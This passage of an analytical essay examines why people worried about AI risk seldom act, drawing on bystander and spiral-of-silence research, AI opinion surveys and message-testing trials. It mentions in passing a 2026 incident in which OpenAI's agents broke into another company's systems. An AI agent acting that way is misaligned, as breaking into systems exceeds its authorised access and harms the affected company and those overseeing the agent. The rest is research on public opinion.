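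The bystander effect is weaker among people who know each other, so a campaign could recruit friends together. A commenter under *Bystander Apathy* notes that in a related experiment 70% of pairs of friends helped, compared with 40% of pairs of strangers.

### What bystanders do in the street

The murder of Kitty Genovese, which started this research, is a poor example of what the research describes. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) reviewed the trial transcripts in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*. The prosecution called five residents from the flats overlooking the street, three of whom had seen Genovese with her attacker. None of the three reported seeing a stabbing. One man shouted and scared the attacker off, and Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of sight. The final attack took place in a stairwell that none of the trial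 witnesses could see into.

Nobody has ever produced a list of the 38 witnesses. A prosecutor in the case did believe that many people had heard the screams and that some had behaved horribly. But residents later said that neighbours had called the police. There was no 911 number then, and officers would often give callers "the bitter edge of their tongues", which shows that fear of an unpleasant reception is sometimes rational.

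All ten of the popular textbooks that Manning and colleagues examined told the story of Genovese's murder and claimed that nobody had intervened or called the police until she was dead. Manning and colleagues accept the laboratory findings, which don't depend on whether the story is true. But they argue that the story led psychologists to think of groups as a danger, and made them slow to study how groups can encourage people to help.

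Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied that neglected question in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), using footage of real conflicts. From 1,225 clips recorded by street-camera operators in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, they kept 219 that were clear enough to analyse and showed a conflict that began before any police arrived. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of the clips, at least one bystander tried to help, for instance by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or comforting the victim. The odds that somebody would help rose by a factor of 1.1 with each additional bystander.

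The researchers defined helping generously, but they couldn't detect help given by shouting because the footage was silent. The footage came only from busy central areas, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking. The researchers note that their results don't test the bystander effect, because they didn't compare people in groups with people alone. Victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. The average clip showed about 16 bystanders, of whom just under four intervened.

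If a quarter of the Americans who worry about AI wrote to Congress, tens of millions of letters would arrive. ControlAI's 15,000 letters represent fewer than one in a thousand worried Americans, and the share would still be tiny if the true number of letters were many times higher. In the seizure experiment, helping fell from 85% to 31% in the largest group. An effect of that size can't reduce a majority to a fraction of 1%. Diffusion of responsibility may well make Dana less likely to write, but it can't be the main reason so few worried people write unless it is vastly stronger for politics than for emergencies.

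### The fear of seeming incompetent

Researchers mostly inferred embarrassment in the bystander experiments. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, asked about it directly. They began with the spiral of silence, a theory by the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. According to the theory, people look for signs of what others think and say less if they seem to be in the minority. Their silence makes their view look even rarer, so others who share it go quiet too.

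Geiger and Swim wanted to know what people fear about bringing up climate change. A speaker might expect others to dislike her for being a nag or an alarmist, or to lose respect for her because she doesn't seem to know what she is talking about. Studies of women who put up with sexist remarks had pointed to the fear of being disliked, but Geiger and Swim suspected that the fear of seeming incompetent would matter more for climate change because it is a scientific subject.

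In one study, 305 students at Pennsylvania State University who did not doubt climate change reported what they thought other students believed about it. About six weeks later, they imagined working on a project in the library with four classmates. In the scenario, the group gets distracted, the conversation turns to the weather, and the student considers mentioning climate change. Students who believed that most others were concerned were more willing to bring it up. Those who thought otherwise expected to come across as less competent, and this expectation accounted for some of their reluctance, while expecting to be disliked did not.

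This result can't show that beliefs about others cause silence, because a confident student might both assume that others agree with her and enjoy talking. Geiger and Swim therefore ran a classroom experiment. According to Munoz's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they told half of the classes that most other people were concerned about climate change and the other half that most were not. Students who heard that most people weren't concerned were less willing to discuss climate change in small groups. Again, those who expected to seem less competent were less willing to talk.

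This is the best evidence here that embarrassment keeps people quiet about a shared danger, but it has weaknesses. Every class received one message or the other, so the difference could mean that good news encouraged students, which is the only effect a campaign could use, or that false bad news silenced them. Munoz describes the outcome as discussing the topic, but in the paper's own summary it is willingness to discuss it, which is closer to a stated intention than to behaviour.

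The "inaccurate" students may also have been less wrong than that label suggests. In a pilot survey of 365 students, 47% were alarmed or concerned about climate change. The majority appears only after adding the 40% in the "cautious" category, so a student who guessed that most of her classmates were not especially concerned was arguably right.

Larger studies suggest that correcting such misjudgments does little. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,653 adults in 11 countries, some of whom were told how many people accept that humans are changing the climate. Among those told, willingness to express an opinion rose by 0.05 on a standardised scale, with a 90% interval from −0.02 to 0.11, so the true effect could be zero.

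Broader research on the spiral of silence has found a similar pattern. In 2018 the communication researchers Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. People were more willing to voice a political opinion when they thought others agreed, but the correlation was only about 0.1, so perceived agreement accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. The connection was stronger when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. Fear of disagreement therefore probably matters more when Dana talks to people at lunch than when she emails Congress.

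If the competence finding carries over to AI, reassuring Dana that her colleagues are also worried would solve only part of her problem. She may be sure they would sympathise and still dread one of them asking how a chatbot is supposed to kill anybody.

### What business is it of yours?

A person can expect everyone to agree with her and still feel that an issue isn't hers to raise. The psychologist Dale Miller traced this feeling to a shared belief about motives. A blogger quotes his summary of the theory in *The norm of self-interest* (2007): Western cultures have a norm that self-interest is, and ought to be, a powerful influence on what people do. The norm affects both how people act and the reasons they give, so they talk as though they care more about their material interests than they do.

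The theory describes a loop like the spiral of silence. If people expect campaigners to act out of self-interest, they find a campaigner with nothing to gain strange and wonder about her real motive. People with nothing to gain foresee this and don't campaign. That leaves only those with something to gain, which seems to confirm that nobody else cares. People may therefore sometimes look selfish because they are conforming to a norm. *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, a critical discussion of Miller's work, takes this idea seriously partly because it challenges the common assumption that self-interest is the ultimate motive of human action.

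Rebecca Ratner and Miller tested the consequences for activism in four studies published in 2001. Participants predicted that others would think badly of them if they took action for a cause in which they had no stake. Participants in another study did report surprise and anger when they learned of someone who had done this. People also felt more comfortable taking action, and expected a warmer reception, when they read that an issue mattered more to their own sex than to the opposite sex.

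Ratner and Miller's study is the most useful of the four for campaigners. They asked students to support a campaign against a proposal that would harm only one sex. Some students saw a neutral name for the campaign group, while others saw a name that explicitly included both men and women. Students whose own sex stood to lose were more likely to take part than students with no stake when the name was neutral, but about equally likely when it was inclusive.

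The new name made it clear that the campaign was also for people without a stake, and this seems to have been enough, although it gave nobody a material interest or a better argument. A graduate student's note in Wikisum, an archive of reading summaries, reduces the paper to the claim that people act on their beliefs only if they have a stake in the issue. The name study shows why "only" is too strong. Still, the participants were American students responding to a single request, and supporting a campaign for one afternoon is much easier than joining a movement.

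Moral conviction can have a similar effect. In a 2009 book chapter, Miller, Daniel Effron and S. V. Zak argued that outrage alone doesn't lead people to protest, because they also need to feel that protesting is their place. In four studies in 2012, Effron and Miller found that the more closely participants connected a political issue with their moral values, the more comfortable they felt advocating on it, and the less confused they were when other people did. In two of the studies, participants thought crime victims were more entitled to special treatment if the crime had violated the victims' own moral values.

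These effects were strongest where people had no material interest in the issue, which suggests that a moral conviction can substitute for one. Effron and Miller found no sign that the participants were just expressing stronger opinions. But people who feel comfortable about advocacy may still not do it, and people who already campaign may come to describe their cause in moral terms.

If an onlooker asks Dana, "Why do you care?", she can point to a stake, such as the money the policy will cost her, or to a moral conviction that the policy is wrong. Expertise can help her answer a different challenge, "How would you know?" Researchers who study standing have paid less attention to this second challenge, and the relevant evidence comes mostly from other experiments.

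Some laboratory evidence suggests that expertise needn't matter. In one version of the seizure experiment, each student believed that the only other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students in this version reported the fit before it ended, in an average of 60 seconds, though they could easily have left the matter to him. Five people are too few to settle anything, but Darley and Latané offer a helpful explanation: pulling a drowning man out of the water takes skill, while reporting an emergency to somebody qualified does not.

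Writing to a representative looks like a way for Dana to report a public danger to someone whose job is to deal with it. Campaigns usually also want her to support a particular bill or a halt to a particular kind of research, and she may feel that this requires her to know whether the policy would work.

Even trained people hesitate to speak when they doubt their competence. Geiger and Swim cite earlier research on educators who teach science outside schools. The more these educators worried about explaining climate change competently, the more likely they were to avoid discussing it at length with visitors, although talking to the public about science was their job.

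### If everyone has a stake in AI

The experiments on standing relied on issues that affected only some people. Human extinction would affect everyone, so anyone who takes the risk seriously has a stake in it. If Dana still feels that she isn't entitled to speak, it is more likely because she thinks she lacks expertise. This is an inference from experiments on other issues, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on AI. The closest support is Geiger and Swim's finding that people who stayed quiet about climate change feared seeming incompetent.

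There are two reasons to doubt the inference. First, a stake may give people standing only when it sets them apart. A woman who campaigns against a cut that harms women can explain why she in particular is speaking, but Dana can't, because everyone shares her stake in avoiding extinction. Second, people can have an enormous stake without feeling it. Someone who accepts that AI could end the world may still see this as a matter for scientists in California, just as the people in the smoke experiment stayed in their seats.

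Anyone can hold a moral conviction, and Effron and Miller's results suggest that people who see AI as a moral issue would feel more comfortable speaking about it. But people who moralise about a subject they can't explain may expect to look even more foolish than before.

The norm of self-interest may also affect what Dana says if she does speak. As a bookkeeper, she has an obvious material interest in AI because software could take over her job, and nobody would question her standing to write to Congress about that. She might therefore write about jobs even if extinction worries her more, and her representative would conclude that voters care mainly about jobs. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on AI either.

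An inexpensive experiment modeled on Ratner and Miller's name study could test whether people who worry about AI hold back because they feel they lack expertise. Researchers would show them the same petition under one of two randomly assigned names, one neutral and one that explicitly includes people without technical knowledge, and count the signatures. If feeling unqualified holds people back, the inclusive name should raise signatures mostly among those who say they know little about AI.

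## What surveys show about confidence, control and what others think

Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people about AI, but their polls measure worry much better than confidence. The polls also raise the possibility that people who worry about AI keep quiet because they worry about other things more, which would weaken explanations based on embarrassment or lack of standing.

### How much people worry, and for whom

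Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in late June 2026 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021, when 37% were more concerned. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became widely known, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Among adults under 30, however, it has kept rising and reached 55%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew finished its interviews two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so the results don't show how Americans reacted to that.

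Other pollsters get very different numbers. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that 36% of Americans were more excited than concerned and 33% were more concerned than excited. In Pew's survey that year, people who were more concerned outnumbered those who were more excited by five to one. The wording or the sample could explain the gap, and either way it is unwise to treat a difference between two organisations' results as a trend.

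People also tend to see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 American adults how risky they thought AI would be for society, for the average American and "for you personally". On a five-point scale, 49% chose one of the top two points for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. At least half of those who saw a high risk to society didn't see a high risk to themselves. In a smaller exercise for the website Clearer Thinking, described in Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, only 2.4% of participants worried more about themselves than about society.

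British workers show the same pattern. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) draws on an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over. Among those in work, 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, but only 38% worried about losing their own job to it.

This matters for psychological standing because, in the experiments on campaigns that affected only one sex, people held back when they had no stake of their own. Someone who thinks AI endangers society but not her may feel the same reluctance, even though she is part of society. The surveys don't test this, but they suggest that many worried people lack the personal stake that makes speaking up feel natural.

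Moral conviction can substitute for a personal stake in giving people a sense of standing to speak. But Eom and colleagues found that only 24% of respondents agreed to any degree that creating AI "is a matter of right and wrong", while 39% disagreed and 37% did neither. Yet 59% of the same sample agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should never be crossed", which sounds like a moral objection. People may feel uneasy about AI without seeing this as a moral position they could defend in public.

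### Did fear of losing control of AI halve?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, co-written by staff at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to get the public more engaged with AI, puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60% and describes it as holding steady. This contradicts a claim made online in 2026 that Seismic had found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. If that claim were true, the gap between concern and action would be closing because people had stopped worrying.

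Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. This was a single round of interviews, so it can't show a two-year fall. Anyone who reports such a fall must have compared Seismic's result with someone else's earlier poll, which probably used different wording and covered different countries. The 67% figure in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI.

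The 60% figure has a milder version of the same problem. The paper supports it with a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own from 2025, but two polls by different organisations are weak evidence that concern held steady. Still, the figure comes from people who worked on the survey, and it fits better with Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival. The halving looks like a mistake.

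### Sex, income and education

Women worry about AI more than men do in every survey here that compares them, though the difference is usually modest. In a Wisconsin-run survey, Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men saw a high risk to society. In the UK AI Compass, a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults presented in Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, women were ten percentage points more likely than men to be concerned. Seismic's press release gives a much higher figure, that women are "2.2 times more concerned about AI than men". This can't be a ratio of the shares of women and men who are concerned, because 2.2 times the 45% of men in Eom and colleagues' survey would be 99% of women.

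Poorer people also tend to be warier of AI. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41% of people with household incomes below $35,000 supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 59% of those with incomes above $200,000. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that well-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them, while people who already feel let down see it as another thing making their lives less secure. If that is right, many of the people with the strongest complaints about AI also have the least faith that anyone in power will listen.

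Worry varies less consistently with education. Among Americans, 48% of those whose education ended at high school saw a high risk to society, as did 48% of those with a four-year degree. In Diffusion's survey, 63% of British graduates were concerned, compared with 72% of non-graduates. But in the King's survey, graduate workers were more likely than other workers to fear for their own jobs (45% against 34%) and more likely to be excited that AI might make those jobs easier or more interesting.

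Worrying more doesn't make a person more confident about speaking, and pollsters have rarely asked about that confidence directly. The best substitute in the King's survey is how often people chose "don't know". When asked whether AI would destroy jobs quickly enough to cause civil unrest, 31% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 10% of university students. Nobody knows the answer, so the difference probably reflects willingness to give an opinion more than knowledge of labour markets. Students are also younger and use AI differently, so education may not be what makes them bolder.

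### Understanding AI and feeling able to discuss it

In Diffusion's survey, 71% of British adults said they were somewhat or very familiar with AI, and 60% had used a tool such as ChatGPT. Lack of knowledge could still explain some people's silence, because someone can be familiar with AI without understanding its risks. Dana, for example, uses AI to draft her invoices, but that won't help her when a colleague asks how a chatbot could kill anybody.

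Eom and colleagues asked Americans about hallucination, the jargon for an AI system producing false statements as if they were true. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounded definitive, but only 40% said they knew what people meant when they said AI was hallucinating. Many people therefore understand the problem without knowing its name. Those who think they need the vocabulary to join the conversation will underrate what they know.

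The same survey asked people how they would divide future public debate about AI policy. On average, they wanted 57% of it to focus on science and 42% on the public's values. That would give non-scientists plenty to contribute, but someone who expects most of the debate to be about science might still not take part. In one of Diffusion's focus groups, Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

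Learning more about AI doesn't seem to make people less worried. Diffusion sorted its respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the three groups with the highest AI use, all above 80%, the share who were concerned ranged from 27% to 81%. Explaining the technology might still make worried people more willing to talk, but the survey gives no reason to expect it to reduce their worry.

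### Who has any control?

The polls mostly measure people's sense of personal control, which is one of at least two forms of felt control. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 70% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. In Seismic's survey, people described AI and technological change as something that happens to them.

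Confidence in political control is also low. Diffusion found that 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Research on collective action would predict that people who hold both views won't act, because they want something done and don't trust the government to do it. But Chioma, a policy researcher in one of Diffusion's focus groups, argued that only governments can make rules, so people have to demand that governments become capable of making them. She said that giving up on rules because one had given up on government "would be surrender".

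People who feel they can't influence AI policy can still do something about AI in private. In the June 2026 King's survey, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. Their most common reason was concern about privacy and security, followed by a preference for working the way they already did. Similarly, participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility describes these people badly, because they have accepted responsibility for looking after themselves.

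### Worry and action in the same survey

Section after section of polling on AI asks what people feel and stops there. Diffusion also asked what they had done politically in the past year. The results cover four of its six groups:

| Group | Share of UK adults | Concerned about AI | Have used an AI tool | Political activity in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 52% | 57% signed a petition; about 25% contacted their MP |
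| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 82% | 53% signed a petition; about 25% contacted their MP |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 44% | 53% did nothing |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 81% | 45% did nothing |

These activities could have been about any issue, not just AI. But people who contacted an MP about AI can't outnumber people who contacted an MP at all, so the gap between the share who are concerned and the share who contacted an MP about AI is at least 72 percentage points among the Alarmed Populists (97 minus 25) and at least 56 among the Pragmatic Sceptics (81 minus 25). For petitions, which take less effort, the minimum gaps are 40 and 28 points. The real gaps for AI are probably much larger.

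Diffusion concludes that energetic voters will punish politicians who fail to regulate AI, while voters who prefer a lighter touch mostly won't turn out. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because people who are active and worried about AI may be putting all their effort into another cause, such as saving a library.

The figures are more useful for ruling out explanations. The first two groups contain more than a third of British adults. If a quarter of them contacted an MP within a year, that is about 9% of the adult population, or several million people, nearly all of whom worry about AI. The true number is likely to be lower, because people tend to overstate their civic activity and those who dislike politics are less inclined to answer surveys about it. But the people who did contact an MP know how to do it and feel entitled to on at least one subject. Whatever stops them from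 writing about AI must have something to do with AI, or with how it ranks against the subjects they do write about.

Credentials and familiarity with AI also made little difference between the Pragmatic Sceptics and the Alarmed Populists. The Pragmatic Sceptics have the largest share of people in professional and managerial households of any group and are far more likely than the Alarmed Populists to have used AI, but they were no more likely to sign a petition or contact an MP. Only 3% of the Alarmed Populists trusted the government to control AI, but that didn't keep them from political activity in general.

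The correlations in this survey and the others here don't show that low confidence causes silence. A quarter of the Uncertain Middle couldn't say whether they were excited or concerned about AI, fewer than half had used it, and most had done nothing political all year. But they may have been inactive because they dislike politics, and people who ignore politics probably also have few opinions about AI. The Market Optimists, who use AI constantly, were nearly as inactive.

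The King's survey found a gap between worrying about AI specifically and talking about it, although it asked about conversations at home rather than advocacy. Half of British parents with children under 30 worried about how AI would affect their child's career, but only 31% of parents with children aged 11 to 29 had talked to their child about it. Some of these parents may think a 12-year-old is too young to worry about this, or may not know what advice to give. But parents can hardly expect others to have this conversation for them, and they don't risk ridicule from strangers, so their silence shows that people can worry about AI without mentioning it even when these two obstacles are weak.

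### Why intentions are a poor guide

Seismic tried to identify people who were ready to act but had not yet done so. Respondents placed themselves on a scale between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs. Analysts reduced the answers to a smaller number of underlying attitudes and used a statistical model to sort people into 20 groups. They picked five that seemed closest to civic action, with names such as Anxious Alarmists and Stressed Strivers. Seismic's founder, Sander Volten, compared these groups to tinder-dry parts of a forest, where one scandal could start a fire.

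This method can find people with similar attitudes, but it can't show that they will act. A respondent who says she would contact her representative is predicting her behaviour without having to give up an evening or face her colleagues afterwards. Seismic's later test, in which Americans said which messages would make them most likely to act, has the same weakness.

### Low priority as a rival explanation

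People who are concerned about AI may not act because they have limited time and other issues worry them more. This explanation is simpler than embarrassment or doubts about standing. Researchers call the importance people attach to an issue its salience. When Diffusion asked British adults which issues mattered most, 29% named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the National Health Service and 11% jobs. AI was in the low single digits. In the five countries Seismic surveyed, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

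Search data also suggest that many people were not very interested in AI risk, and despite their limits they are some of the better evidence for this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 extinction statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searching is private and requires no standing, so if fear of judgment were the main thing holding people back, they should have been looking the subject up. But some people may have avoided the subject because it frightened them, and others may have searched for something plainer, such as whether ChatGPT is dangerous. The data also stop before the events of 2026.

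In a more recent poll by the research firm Public First, however, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries included AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The poll covered different countries from Seismic's and asked a different question. Someone can expect AI to be one of the biggest problems of the next five years and still write a letter about her rent this month.

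*Diffusion* argues that AI already affects the issues people do put first, because software now helps to set insurance premiums and reject job applicants. A voter who writes to her MP about an absurd premium may be complaining about an algorithm without mentioning AI. Campaigners and researchers measuring the gap would miss her complaint if they counted only letters about AI.

Low priority can't explain why everyone who worries about AI stays quiet. If only 2% of British adults put AI first, that would still be around a million people, while protests about AI in London have drawn hundreds. Low priority may also be partly a result of the other obstacles, since people who believe they can't affect something have a good reason to stop thinking about it, and then they tell pollsters it isn't important to them. Comparing worried people who rank AI first with equally worried people who rank it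 tenth would help separate the explanations. If the first group writes to politicians in large numbers, low priority is the main reason for the silence, but if they are nearly as quiet as the second group, something else is stopping them.

### Guessing what other people think

Climate researchers have measured another possible reason for silence, the belief that few others agree. In 2022, Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber published a survey in which more than 6,000 Americans guessed what share of the country supported measures such as a carbon tax and a switch to renewable electricity. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, depending on the policy, while the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%.

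Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar error around the world in 2024. They surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and asked whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, but people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. Those who guessed low may have been predicting how many people would actually pay, rather than how many would say yes. That explanation doesn't apply to the American survey, where people only had to guess how many others supported a policy.

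A mistake about public opinion on AI would have to be fairly large to count as pluralistic ignorance. If 85% of the British public want stronger AI laws and a supporter guesses 65%, she is wrong but still knows that she is in the majority. Guesses about very large majorities also tend to be too low because there is more room for error below 85% than above it. The climate guesses are more striking because they fell below half, so people mistook a majority for a minority. The British figure for AI, like Gallup's 2025 finding that 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if these slowed development, measures people's own views and not what they think others believe.

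People may misjudge public opinion less on AI than on climate change, for two reasons. Americans see climate policy as a partisan fight and may overestimate how many people are on the other side. On AI, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between parties, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans seeing a high risk to society. Newspapers have also reported public worry about AI so often in 2026 that it would be hard to miss.

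Dana may still mistake her colleagues' use of AI for approval. Use can be a misleading sign, since 82% of the Pragmatic Sceptics have used AI tools and 81% are concerned about where AI is going. To find out what her colleagues think, she would have to ask them. Telling her the national figure might do little, judging by the 11-country experiment on climate change.

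## Randomised tests of messages about AI risk

Campaigners who want more people to speak up about AI disagree about what to tell them. Some lead with extinction, while others think this puts people off and prefer to start with lost jobs, children's safety or the water and electricity that data centres use. Several groups have now tested such messages. The findings below concern AI, except for one study of climate messages and the psychology that researchers have used to explain the results.

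In the better tests, researchers assign messages to people at random. The groups are then alike on average, so if one becomes more willing to act, the message is the likely reason. It is harder to explain why the message worked. If more people speak out after reading about data centres than after reading about extinction, they may have felt less foolish or more entitled to an opinion, or they may just have been angrier.

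### Social Change Lab's British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers preregistered their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay by a tech founder who is new to AI safety, reports that on an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score of all.

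The essay gives no formula for the index, but since the top score is exactly 100, the researchers probably expressed each result as a percentage of the best one. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did about a seventh as well as environmental harm, not that 14% of people were willing to act. Whether that difference is large depends on how much effect environmental harm had. If reading about it raised the share of people willing to act by 10 percentage points, extinction raised the share by 1.4 points, and a campaign would have good reason to take the gap into account. If environmental harm raised the share by only 2 points, extinction raised it by about 0.3, and the choice of topic would hardly matter.

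Those sums assume a control group that read nothing about AI, but the essay doesn't describe one. Without that baseline, the trial could rank the harms against each other but couldn't show whether reading about extinction made people more or less willing to act than before.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Few studies of AI messages measure behaviour in this way, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, and the essay doesn't break it down by topic. Social Change Lab had planned eight conditions in each country, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors. If the British trial kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups could easily differ by five or six percentage points by chance alone.

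The number of signatures is still interesting, but the signers had just read about the subject, the petition was in front of them, and presumably nobody they knew was watching. Dana had to find her representative's contact form, decide what to ask for and send the message unprompted. The trial can't show how many of the signers would have done that.

A second trial by someone else would also be useful. The essay repeats the mistaken claim that fear of losing control of AI has halved, and it garbles one of Seismic's explanations for extinction's poor results, so its summary of this trial may contain errors too. According to the proposal, Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Preregistration limits how much this background could have helped environmental harm rank first, but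 a repeat by researchers with no history in climate activism would be reassuring.

### Anger, timing and concern for others

According to the essay, the researchers identified three things that move people from concern to action. The first is anger, the only emotion that predicted action. The second is timing, since people respond more to harm that is arriving now. The third is concern for others, especially people they feel responsible for.

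Participants read randomly assigned messages, but their anger wasn't randomly assigned. Those who already distrusted technology companies may have been quicker both to get angry and to sign, in which case making other people angry wouldn't necessarily make them sign. The effect of timing is also unclear. Environmental damage is happening now and extinction isn't, but they also differ in how familiar they are, who is to blame and whether people find them embarrassing to mention. To isolate timing, researchers would have to describe the same harm to everyone and vary only the date.

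Anger may also work best alongside positive emotions. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* tested 17 interventions on 31,324 American adults. The interventions that most increased climate advocacy evoked both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride.

Stories of outrage leading to action can also be unreliable. Waging Nonviolence describes the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit as a rallying point for activists, who then forced cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition. His case did make people angry, but it can't have caused San Francisco's ban, which passed in May 2019, before police arrested him in January 2020.

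A test of stories about AI, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, complicates the claim about timing. The most compelling story described an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story set in a hypothetical future; the rest came from news reports. A future danger can evidently hold people's attention if it happens to a particular person. The write-up contrasts this story with a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, cell by cell. That request alarms AI safety researchers, but most readers would struggle to see what could go wrong. The victim, the poison or the quality of the writing may have made the nerve agent story compelling, but one story can't show which, and people who find a story compelling don't necessarily act on it.

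News events can also change the results. Social Change Lab's researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images peaked. The trial took place four months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A message about losing control of AI might still come last, or it might do better now that there is a real event to cite.

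### Making people choose between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a test that the Seismic Foundation and the communications agency Blue State ran on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

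This technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People asked to rate the importance of several things often rate them all as very important, and MaxDiff avoids this problem. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than as worst, and below zero if the reverse is true.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People tended to reject the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, although it came fourth out of six among 18–24-year-olds.

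MaxDiff measures preferences between messages, so some message has to rank below the others even if all of them work. Suppose Dana would write to Congress after reading about either jobs or extinction, but finds jobs slightly more compelling. Every time she sees the two together, the jobs message gains a point over the extinction message. Her neighbour, who would never write to anyone, also has to choose between the messages, and his choices count as much as hers. No group saw only messages about extinction, and the researchers didn't count letters or signatures. The results show which message a campaign should probably choose if it can send only one, but not whether any of them would get people to act.

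Each theme had three messages, so one bad message could also sharply lower a theme's average. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of a single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to about zero. Unlucky wording may also have hurt the existential risk messages, though the paper argues that theme mattered more than style.

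The most effective message differed between the two tests. Messages about jobs did best in the American test, which included no environmental messages, but came well behind messages about environmental harm in the British one. The jobs result may also be less useful than it seems, since people in Seismic's focus groups rarely connected job losses with politics. But messages about extinction came last in both tests, and because the tests were run in different countries with different methods, that agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

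Seismic's staff campaign on AI and had been recommending everyday themes before they ran this test, so they were already committed to its result. Their interests don't obviously favour it, though, and they aren't sceptics about extinction. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they find it counterintuitive that the same warnings don't move most people.

### Does the thought of death put people off?

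*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for the failure of messages about extinction.

The first is that people avoid reminders of death. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who think about their own death become so anxious that they defend themselves, often by clinging harder to their existing worldview. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone would therefore dismiss the message to protect herself.

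The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large something becomes when it keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but most people guess far less. They may therefore find it unrealistic that AI systems could improve themselves and rapidly become dangerous.

The third is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

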